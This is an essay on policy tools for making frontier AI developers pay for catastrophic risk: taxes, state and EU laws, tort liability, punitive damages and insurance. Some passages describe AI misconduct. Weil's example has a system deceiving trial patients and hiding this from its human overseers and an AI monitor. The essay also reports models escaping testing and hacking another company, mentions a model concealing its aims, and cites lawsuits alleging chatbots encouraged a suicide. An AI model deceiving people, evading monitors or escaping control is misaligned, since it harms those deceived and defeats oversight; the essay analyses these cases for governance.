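A government can order a specific precaution, such as the barrier at the quarry. To do this well, it has to know that steel barriers stop boulders. It does not have to put a price on the villagers' lives, or know whether the boulder has a one in ten or a one in five chance of falling.

There is much less agreement about what works for AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a lack of stable scientific consensus and attributes it to the pace of technological change. Standards bodies wrote most of their AI guidance for narrower systems, and some newer practices may undermine established ways of managing risk. A law that required today's tests could make developers pay for useless work for years.

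California and New York avoid this problem by requiring each large developer to write its own safety framework and penalising it for breaking that framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can write itself an easy framework or amend the one it has. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer that amends its framework only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

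Outside audits make regulators less dependent on what developers tell them, but auditors also need a standard to judge against. They can check that a company ran the tests it promised much more easily than whether those tests would catch a dangerous model.

Licence fees have the more modest purpose of paying for the inspectors. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, take as their precedent the fees that tobacco companies pay towards their own regulation in the United States. Even small fees could make a difference. For the 2026 financial year, Congress provided up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that works on AI standards and testing. Another $10 million a year from developers could roughly double that.

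A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the harm that an activity is expected to do to other people. The government has to know how large the harm is, but not how to prevent it, because the tax gives the company a reason to find out. If the government valued each of the 20 expected deaths at the quarry at $10 million, the tax would be $200 million, and the company would spend $1 million on a barrier to avoid it.

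In that case, the government could badly misestimate the harm and still save the village, since any tax above $1 million would make the barrier worth building. Accuracy matters more when a precaution costs about as much as the harm it prevents, which might be true of giving up a profitable model. The tournament forecasters' highest estimate of the chance of 800 million deaths was 35 times their lowest, so a tax based on the highest estimate would be 35 times as large as one based on the lowest.

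The tax must also fall when the company makes its activity safer, but nobody can yet measure how much a safeguard has reduced a model's risk. A tax on computing power avoids this difficulty by charging every training run at the same rate, regardless of its safeguards. This encourages developers to train less but gives them no reason to train more safely. A tax that rewarded good safeguards would require much the same knowledge as setting a safety standard.

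### Two developers in a race

Without a tax, developers might not be careful, even though a global catastrophe would hurt them too. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a model of two rivals to explain why. Each can release an extremely powerful AI system, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If the system turns out to be unsafe, both suffer the same loss, so waiting protects neither from the other's mistakes.

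Let *V* be the value of the prize, *p* the probability that the system is safe, *I* the cost of the investment, and *D* the loss to each rival in a catastrophe. Going first is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and coming second is worth −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both, so it cancels out, and going first is better whenever

*V* > *I*/*p*.

A developer releases its system once the prize multiplied by the chance of success exceeds the investment, regardless of how large the catastrophe could be.

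Now suppose that whoever releases an unsafe system must make a payment *P*. The rival that came second does not owe it, so it does not cancel out, and the threshold rises to

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *p*)*P*)/*p*.

For example, suppose the investment is $100 billion, the chance of safety is 80 percent, and the loss to each rival is $1 trillion. Without the payment, a developer releases its system if the prize exceeds $125 billion. A payment of $500 billion raises that threshold to $250 billion. Someone who cared equally about both rivals would wait until the prize exceeded $625 billion. Developers would do the same under what Tan calls the double liability rule, which sets the payment at twice the loss to either rival, or $2 trillion in this example.

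Tan accepts that no company or country could put up twice the cost of global ruin. The rule is more useful for disasters that people would survive, and smaller payments still raise the threshold. Because no court could collect after human extinction, Tan wants developers to deposit the money before release, for instance with an independent custodian. A developer would get its deposit back if its system proved safe. It would lose the deposit if it released the system without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong.

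The formula assumes that the developer pays only if the system is unsafe. Under this arrangement, a developer that released an uncertified system would lose its deposit for certain, so a smaller deposit would have the same effect. In the example, a $400 billion deposit would be enough to raise the threshold to $625 billion. That deposit equals the expected loss to the two rivals, so it would work like a Pigouvian tax on releasing a system without a certificate. A developer with a certificate would pay nothing, which fits the view that careful companies owe less than reckless ones. But the certificate would have to be good evidence of safety, and Ziosi and colleagues give reasons to doubt that anyone knows how to issue such a certificate.

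A bigger problem is that Tan's model includes only the rivals' own losses. The rivals are countries, so those losses could include the deaths of hundreds of millions of their citizens. If the rivals were companies, nearly all the victims would be outsiders, and a payment of twice a company's own loss would be far too small because it would have to cover everyone else's losses as well.

In the model, a sincere concern for safety can also speed up a race. Suppose a developer in the example thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe, but its rival's only 70 percent. By its own estimate, going first lowers the chance of a catastrophe by ten percentage points, which is worth $100 billion to the developer and offsets its whole investment. It would therefore release its system for any prize, however small. Two rivals could each believe that their own system is the safer one, and at least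 one of them would be wrong.

Payments also don't change the prize, and a country that expects to dominate the world by winning might think that is worth $400 billion. Tan therefore suggests combining payments with an agreement to share the prize. Guaranteeing the loser 40 percent of the prize would raise the threshold in the example to $625 billion without any payment.

All of this assumes that if one rival holds back, the other will go ahead. Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race starts. In that model, both sides can hold back if they would lose more from a catastrophe than they would gain by going first. A law that binds both companies might create the same situation, though it could not bind a rival in another country.

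### The 2026 case for taxing AI

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI can discourage harmful activities, compensate people who bear the costs of AI, and pay for oversight. Governments already have the staff and auditors to collect taxes. The US Senate can also pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other bills need 60 of its 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A campaign for a tax might therefore be more likely to succeed than one for a safety law.

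Their case is strongest for measurable harms, such as the higher electricity bills that data centres cause for nearby residents. Virginia has approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. For catastrophic risk, they call the probability and the expected harm "inherently speculative", which rules out an accurate Pigouvian tax. But they argue that when a harm is irreversible, a charge should apply at the training stage, not only when customers use the model.

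Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the risks of large models with a tax on unusually high profits. The tax would fall on the companies that gain most from developing such models, but they acknowledge that it would not put a price on any particular harm or distinguish good uses from bad ones. It would reduce the risk mainly through how the government spent the money, and legislators could spend it on something else unless the law reserved it for AI safety.

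A profit tax is also a poor way to charge the companies that are morally liable. A careful developer and a reckless one would owe the same if they were equally profitable, and a reckless developer that was losing money would owe nothing. Developers could also move their training or their reported profits abroad, or lobby for exemptions. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby more tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

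### What developers must do under current laws

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the European Union's AI Act since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, and order a company to fix a model or take it off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The EU has postponed its rules for a separate category of high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports possible fines that are far larger than those in the American state laws.

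California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows a year later. Most of their duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), New York also requires these developers to register and pay a share of the oversight office's costs to operate a frontier model in the state. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027.

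| Law | What large developers must pay for | Maximum penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and a copyright policy; for the most powerful models, also risk testing, safeguards, incident reports and cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 高; Stan |
| California SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, incident reports within 15 days, and a channel for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | AGORA |
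| New York RAISE Act | A framework and reports much like California's, incident reports within 72 hours, registration, and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | New York State Senate |

For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the largest EU fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million, which such a company takes in about every ten and a half minutes. If a precaution costs much more than $1 million, a company that cared only about money would rather pay California's fine, unless it expected many fines or bad publicity.

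The cost of complying may be small as well. Apart from New York's charge, it is mostly staff time spent testing models and writing reports. Both legislatures noted in their laws that major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. That makes the laws easier to obey, but it also lowers advocates' leverage, because money that developers would have spent anyway does not count toward it. The laws may have more effect later if a developer wants to cut safety spending to compete.

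Some serious events also fall outside the reporting rules. In both states, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model could escape from testing and hack another company, as OpenAI's did, without its developer having to report it under that heading. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack by OpenAI's model from a company blog post.

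Enforcement has started on a small scale. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its new powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). New York's AI oversight office hired its first full-time employee in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

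In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the safety rules, and New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. The EU lets anyone file a complaint about a suspected breach. This could be one of the cheapest ways for a bystander to impose a cost on a developer, since a charity with good evidence of a breach could leave the investigation to the Commission. But the Commission has so few staff that it may not get to every complaint.

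A federal law could undo the state AI laws that advocates have won, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reports that Congress had passed no general law on private AI systems by 4 November 2026.

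Federal agencies can also act under existing laws, without new legislation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law, and Axios reported that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could be costly and could change how it designs its models. But consumer protection law mainly concerns unfair or deceptive treatment of customers, so it may not apply to a company that describes a dangerous model honestly.

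### What lobbying budgets can show

張 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta lobbied against the RAISE Act for a year, then expressed support for it a month after the governor signed it. Perhaps the rewrite of the bill had removed the parts they expected to be expensive. They may also have preferred a law that resembled California's to different rules in every state.

The money a bill prompts developers to spend on fighting it adds nothing to the advocates' leverage, because it doesn't make any model safer. If advocates spent $1 million on a bill and developers spent $10 million fighting it, developers would have spent ten times as much as the advocates, but the advocates' leverage would be no higher. The lobbying is a pure loss to society, and it makes the advocates' next campaign more expensive.

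The $10 million would still be weak evidence about the cost of the law, because companies rarely spend more on defeating a bill than they expect to save. But they might be more worried about stricter laws that could follow than about the bill itself. Advocates' spending is also hard to interpret. If ten groups supported a bill that passed, each could claim the whole victory, and together they would claim ten times the effect they had. Estimating the leverage would require knowing how likely the bill was to pass without the campaign and how much extra safety work developers did because it passed.

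### The precedent of lead paint

Campaigns against lead paint are an encouraging precedent for making companies pay for prevention through regulation. The Lead Exposure Elimination Project, a charity that began with a campaign in Malawi in 2020, tests paints on sale in poorer countries and uses the results to persuade governments to set or enforce limits on lead. The charity pays for the tests and the meetings with officials, and manufacturers then have to replace lead pigments and drying agents with other ingredients.

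Suppose such a campaign costs $200,000 and manufacturers spend $600,000 changing their recipes, so the charity's leverage is 3. If the new paint keeps lead away from 100,000 children, the charity has spent $2 per child, and society has spent $8. These figures are invented, and real ones depend heavily on modelling. Researchers can measure the lead in a can of paint, but they have to estimate how many children would have swallowed it as dust or flakes, and how much it would have harmed them. They also have to guess when the government would have acted without the campaign. If it would have acted five years later, the charity can take credit for only five years of safer paint.

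Campaigners for AI safety face the same uncertainty about what would have happened anyway. They also lack two advantages that campaigners against lead paint have. Paint makers already knew how to make lead-free paint, and a regulator can buy a can and have a laboratory test it for lead.

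## Making developers pay through lawsuits and insurance

If the quarry's boulder killed the 200 villagers and a court valued each life at $10 million, the company would owe $2 billion in damages. A one-in-ten chance of owing that much gives the company as strong a reason to build the barrier as the $200 million Pigouvian tax would. The company would build the barrier to avoid being sued, so the rescuers would not have to spend anything.

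Like that tax, damages let the company work out how to prevent the harm. In the AXRP interview, Weil sees this as the main advantage of lawsuits over safety rules, because developers have most of the expertise. If a developer thought releasing a model now carried a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, Weil would want the developer to wait, perhaps six months, until researchers had better tools for examining the model.

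The threat of lawsuits gives a company a reason to prevent harm only if the company expects victims to sue and win, and has enough money to pay the damages. With AI, it is uncertain whether any of these conditions will be met.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, an injured person has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability, on which Bazargan models his view of careful risk-takers, does not require this. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when people do them carefully. Blasting is a standard example, so a quarry whose rubble hits a passer-by must compensate her however careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

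Either rule would probably get the barrier built, since any court would consider a $1 million barrier reasonable when 200 lives are at stake. The rules differ over precautions that no court would think to require. Suppose the company could fund research into a blasting method that might loosen fewer boulders. Under negligence it has little reason to do so, because following the industry's usual practice already gives it a good defence. Under strict liability, it would pay less in damages if fewer boulders came loose. Strict liability also gives the company a reason to blast less often. It makes careful companies pay as well as reckless ones, which McMahan's account of moral responsibility supports and the culpability account does not.

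Negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present, according to the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which applies even to defendants who took reasonable care, is less certain to apply. Courts rarely add to the list of such activities, and they have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. The rule also covers only uncommon activities, so it will fit AI less well as more companies build models with dangerous abilities.

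Weil argues that negligence law leaves a gap when a model causes harm in a way that current science cannot predict or prevent, because a court cannot then identify any reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 British case, a judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan found no lawsuit over a misbehaving model in which the developer had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer that admitted releasing a model it could not make safe would risk punishment by a jury.

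He seems to be right about what courts can do. But a developer's behaviour depends on how it expects juries to decide, and there have been too few cases for anyone to know how they will.

### Why ordinary damages fail for a catastrophe

Suppose the quarry company has only $5 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from the boulder is $500,000, and the $1 million barrier is no longer worth buying to the company. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Weil points out in Noema that once damages are large enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm might get.

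An AI disaster could do this to almost any developer, and some disasters would leave no working courts.

In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage and can choose between three safety programmes. The table shows the cost of each programme plus the expected cost of a catastrophe, first for the company and then for society.

| Programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Company's total under strict liability | Company's total if a court would find the programme reasonable | Society's total |
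|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability, the company would choose the basic programme, which costs it $60 million in all. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced programme if courts accepted that programme as reasonable but not the basic one, because it could then escape liability by spending $50 million. Ramakrishnan takes this as a reason to prefer negligence when the harm could bankrupt the developer.

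His numbers also show how little a negligence rule can achieve here. If courts would accept only the comprehensive programme, the company would still choose the basic one, because $200 million is far more than $60 million, even though society would be much better off with the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan agrees that neither rule is enough for harms this large. He adds that a developer facing ruin after one disaster might take even bigger risks while it waited for the verdict, since only a huge profit could save it.

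Victims also have to prove who harmed them. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank password, she may never learn that AI was involved (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). Even if she does, it may be hard to tell which company is responsible, because one may have trained the model, another adapted it and a third sold it. In most American states, she could collect the full amount from any company that is liable, even if one of the others is bankrupt, and that company would have to recover the others' shares itself.

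Liability does not help with harms that a developer causes indirectly, by putting competitive pressure on other developers. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI responds by taking less care. If OpenAI's next model then hurts someone, no court would make Meta pay.

### Charging for catastrophes that did not happen

Weil wants courts to deal with unpayable damages by charging developers when they have had a lucky escape. If a model causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe punitive damages, which are payments beyond what it takes to compensate the victim. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as pulling the liability forward into cases where compensation is feasible. Weil, in *How Technical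 AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives this formula for the punitive damages *S* that each plaintiff receives:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ/*E*ₐ)

- *N* is the total expected harm, from training and releasing the system, for which nobody could in practice collect compensation.
- *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own harm, which the developer must also compensate in the ordinary way.
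- *C*ₜ is the total expected harm for which victims could collect compensation.
- *E*ₚ measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. If halving the first halves the second, *E*ₚ is 1. If it cuts the second by only 10 percent, *E*ₚ is 0.2.
- *E*ₐ is the average of that measure over all the compensable harms.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average,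 so *N* is $2 billion. Each patient suffered a hundredth of the harm, so each receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

The last fraction in the formula matters when the injuries differ. Suppose the same system also made simple dosing mistakes that injured another 100 patients, causing $100,000 of harm to each. Preventing such mistakes would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so *E*ₚ might be 0.2 for these patients and 1 for those the system deceived, with an average of 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $16.7 million and each of the others about $3.3 million. The developer would still pay $2 billion, but most of it would now be for deception, the failure whose prevention would do more to prevent a catastrophe.

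To estimate *N*, Weil suggests testing the model for each way it might cause a catastrophe. One set of tests would estimate the chance that the model could cause it, and another the chance that it would if it could. Chances of 10 percent and 2 percent, for instance, would give the 0.2 percent in his example. Adding up the chances for all the known ways gives only a minimum, since testers may have missed some. The jury would have to use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made before the release, ignoring anything learned afterwards.

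Weil defines *C*ₜ as expected harm, but he says a court could in practice use the harm that the system has actually done, and he does so in his example. The difficulty is that the developer then pays the $2 billion only if there is an incident to sue over. If the chance of an incident was one in ten, the developer's expected payment before the release was $200 million, a tenth of the harm it was risking. Dividing by the harm expected beforehand, which would be $1 million, corrects for this but raises the total award to $20 billion. If the chance was one in a thousand, the award would have to be $2 trillion, which no developer could pay.

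Weil accepts that his scheme works badly when such incidents, which he calls warning shots, are unlikely, but he sees no strong reason to think they are unlikely. OpenAI's models did give a warning when they escaped and hacked Hugging Face. But one of the dangers people worry about most is a model clever enough to hide its aims until it could get away with more, and such a model would not give a warning.

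### Objections to the formula

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which victims of a careful developer could not prove. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. He argues that punitive damages are meant to deter people whom ordinary damages deter too little, which has little to do with malice.

The Constitution is a more serious obstacle. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be lawful, and the punitive awards in Weil's example are 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples. In 1993, for example, the Court upheld a $10 million award to a company that had lost only $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost it far more. But in 2007, in a case about a smoker's death, the Court ruled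 that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit. Those people would include nearly everyone killed in an AI catastrophe. State courts and legislatures cannot overrule these decisions. A legislature might face fewer constitutional limits if it imposed a separate charge by statute and sent the money to a public fund. Weil already proposes diverting part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

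Juries would also have to estimate the size of a risk that experts disagree about. Weil answers that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would know more when making its estimate because it would have seen how the system failed. He thinks noisy estimates would be good enough if they were not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to what they expect to pay on average.

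Even if juries award the right amount on average, bankruptcy can make a developer's expected payment too low. Suppose the right award is $2 billion, but half of all juries would award nothing and the other half $4 billion. A developer with only $3 billion couldn't pay the larger award in full, so it would expect to pay only $1.5 billion.

Another objection is that developers would try to eliminate the small harms that warn of the uninsurable risk without reducing the risk itself. Weil designed the formula with this in mind. If a developer halves the small harms but leaves the uninsurable risk unchanged, *N* stays the same, and the remaining victims share the same $2 billion. He concedes, however, that a developer that eliminated the small harms completely would owe nothing.

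Liability can also discourage a company from looking for problems, since its own test results may become evidence against it. Ramakrishnan finds this particularly disturbing for AI, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. He suggests that legislatures make developers pay extra if they failed to discover or disclose the harm, or did not hire independent investigators. But he doubts that any change to liability rules would fully remove the motive to avoid looking, and this is one of his main reasons for wanting regulation as well.

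### Should lawsuits or rules come first?

Van der Merwe and his co-authors argued in 2024 that lawsuits should fill gaps until governments regulate AI properly, and support the regulations after that. Cases can take years or decades, and most settle before a judge can clarify the law. Unlike a safety rule, which would bind companies whatever they believed, the threat of damages has less effect on a company that underestimates the danger, and the companies that release models most eagerly may be the ones that underestimate it most.

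Weil replied that lawsuits should be the main tool. Regulators can enforce well-established safety practices, he argued, but nobody yet knows how to make highly capable systems safe, and a rulebook gives companies no reason to find out. He agreed that judges might move too slowly, and wanted legislatures to announce the liability rules before the first disaster. He also agreed that some problems need other tools, since an American court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer, and a private company may be unable to keep a foreign government's hackers from stealing its models.

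Both sides want legislation and would keep some regulation. They disagree mainly about strict liability. Weil thinks it would discourage AI development only when the risks exceed the benefits, and that governments can subsidise any benefits that developers cannot charge for. Ramakrishnan doubts this in his 2026 article. Publishing a model that finds security flaws might help some criminals, but help many more people defend themselves. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the crimes and earn nothing from the crimes it prevented, whereas a court judging negligence can weigh both the harms and the benefits.

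Ramakrishnan would also make it easier for victims to win negligence claims. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, a jury could find the developer careless without further proof. He wants to extend the duty of care because negligence law mostly covers injuries and damaged property. If a model broke into a company's database without damaging anything, tort law might not compensate the company for an expensive investigation of the intrusion.

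### When insurers reduce risk

Suppose the law required the quarry company with $5 million to buy $2 billion of insurance. An insurer that inspected the slope would charge about $200 million without a barrier and very little with one. The company would build the barrier, because it could not otherwise afford to stay in business. But if the insurer never inspected the slope and charged every quarry the same, building the barrier would not lower the company's premium. Insurance would only spread the loss among the insurer's customers. It could even make the danger worse, because a rich company that would have built a barrier to protect its own money would no longer need to. Economists call this moral hazard.

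*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second. Insurers can make customers bear part of each loss, base each customer's premium on their risk, monitor them, and refuse to cover careless ones. Some insurers pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules. Others have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

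Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, so the market already discourages such accidents, but it does much less to protect outsiders. An insurer might also correct other problems in frontier AI. Safety research is expensive, and rivals can copy the results. Developers are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and one company's disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation.

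Trout therefore proposes a narrow legal requirement that the major developers insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. Such an insurer would benefit from safety research no matter which developer used it, and it could not lose customers to a laxer competitor. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance, though it did not fund the study. An insurer owned by the developers might also be too lenient with all of them at once.

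Private insurance can cover only fairly small catastrophes. Trout estimates that any one company can buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, enough for 2,000 deaths at $10 million each. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon could pay that much without going bankrupt, so he does not think insurance would help much with harms too large for them to pay for. He was less sure about smaller developers, but some have grown quickly. Anthropic was taking in about $2 billion a year when he wrote, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that it had taken in $17 billion in a single quarter, though it was still losing money.

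Trout has suggested that the government act openly as the insurer of last resort for disasters that private insurers cannot cover, and charge developers a premium based on the risk they impose. Insurance against human extinction would never pay anyone, so the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax, which the government could spend on safety. Its weakness, like that of any such tax, is that someone must estimate the risk. But developers would pay it in advance, so unlike Weil's punitive damages, it does not depend on a warning shot.

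Weil objects to a similar arrangement for nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. It made American operators buy insurance but limited their liability, which left the public to bear the largest losses. He thinks this is tolerable for reactors because engineers know how to make them safe. A premium that reflected the largest losses would address part of his objection.

### What insurers cover now

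In late 2025, insurance brokers generally expected ordinary business policies to cover most AI mishaps that had happened so far, such as false information or copyright violations. A developer might claim under its professional liability policy if its AI agent put a bug in a customer's code, or under its general liability policy if a machine using its model injured someone. Few of these policies mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute a claim, though courts tend to read unclear policies in the policyholder's favour.

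Insurers had begun to remove the ambiguity by excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, was preparing exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Trout also thought existing policies almost certainly excluded warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure, all of which an AI catastrophe might involve. Limits on each claim ruled out most of the remaining coverage for a catastrophe. He concluded that the economy was largely uninsured against catastrophic AI risks, so insurers had little reason to make developers prevent them.

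### The lawsuits so far

Most of the lawsuits over physical harm concern chatbots and vulnerable users. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports seven more product liability suits against the company that November. In another case, the estate of a murdered woman alleges that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion that she was plotting against him. A California court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases about teenagers, after a Florida judge refused to dismiss the first.

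Several of these suits allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch a model a day before Google's. If juries punish that kind of haste, developers will have a reason to test more carefully for other, larger risks too.

Four nonprofits, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund, have brought the lawsuit most directly aimed at catastrophic risk. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits are not seeking compensation. They rely on a California law against unfair business practices and quote the companies' warnings. *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (Bot Mutiny,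 2026) lists some of the practices they call unlawful, including building AI systems that improve themselves and trying to develop superintelligence. No court had ruled by 13 November.

The plaintiffs will find it hard to win. Under that California law, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a future catastrophe has not yet caused anyone such a loss. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry.

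### Who pays for the lawsuits?

Injured people in the United States usually pay their lawyers nothing in advance. The lawyers take a share of whatever they win, so they invest their own money in cases that look profitable. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm paid this way, and the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit, brought the seven suits of November 2025. Taxpayers fund suits by states, such as the Florida Attorney General's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, which is based partly on consumer protection law.

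Lawsuits cost a bystander least when the damages are large, because somebody else will pay for the suit in return for a share. When plaintiffs only ask a court to stop something, there are no winnings to divide, so donors to the nonprofits may have to cover most of the cost. California reduces this burden a little by letting courts order the losing side to pay the lawyers of plaintiffs who enforce an important public right, but the donors still bear the cost if the plaintiffs lose.

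The punitive damages Weil proposes would change this. A lawyer who could earn a third of a $20 million award would look hard for cases in which a model had nearly caused a catastrophe. A foundation might therefore get more for its money by campaigning for such damages than by paying for individual suits.

### New liability rules and proposed shields

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon make it easier for victims in Europe to win compensation. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if its defective product injures someone, damages private property or destroys personal data. Courts can order the manufacturer to hand over evidence. If the technology is so complex that a victim would struggle to prove the defect, or that it caused the harm, a court may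 presume either one once the victim has shown that it is likely.

The directive has gaps that matter for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a company hacked by an AI model could not. In most countries, a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect, and a developer might argue this about a model's unexpected behaviour. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue for negligence involving AI.

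A 2025 California law stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Congress, would let people sue AI developers under rules like those for defective products. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The model bill would also let victims sue as a group and prevent developers from using contracts to pass the cost to others or to make people give up their right to sue.

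Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield them from many lawsuits over errors that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make when using AI, if the developers published certain information about their models. The shield would not cover recklessness. The same year, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters said it would prevent liability rules from differing between states. Weil argued against the ban in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

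A liability shield that depends on meeting safety standards is easier to defend than an unconditional one, because developers must take at least some precautions to qualify. But van der Merwe and colleagues warn that developers would have little reason to do more than the standards require. That would be a serious drawback while nobody knows which precautions work.

### The tobacco settlement

For about 40 years, American smokers sued tobacco companies and almost always lost, largely because juries thought the plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. In 1994 Mississippi instead sued the companies for what its taxpayers, who had not chosen to smoke, had spent on treating sick smokers. Other states followed, and in November 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years, with further payments after that. Four other states, including Mississippi, had already settled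 for about $40 billion.

The states risked little of their own money, because many hired private lawyers who would be paid only if they won. Arbitrators awarded about $8.2 billion to the lawyers for Florida, Mississippi and Texas. The tobacco companies paid these fees on top of the three states' settlements, which were worth more than $30 billion.

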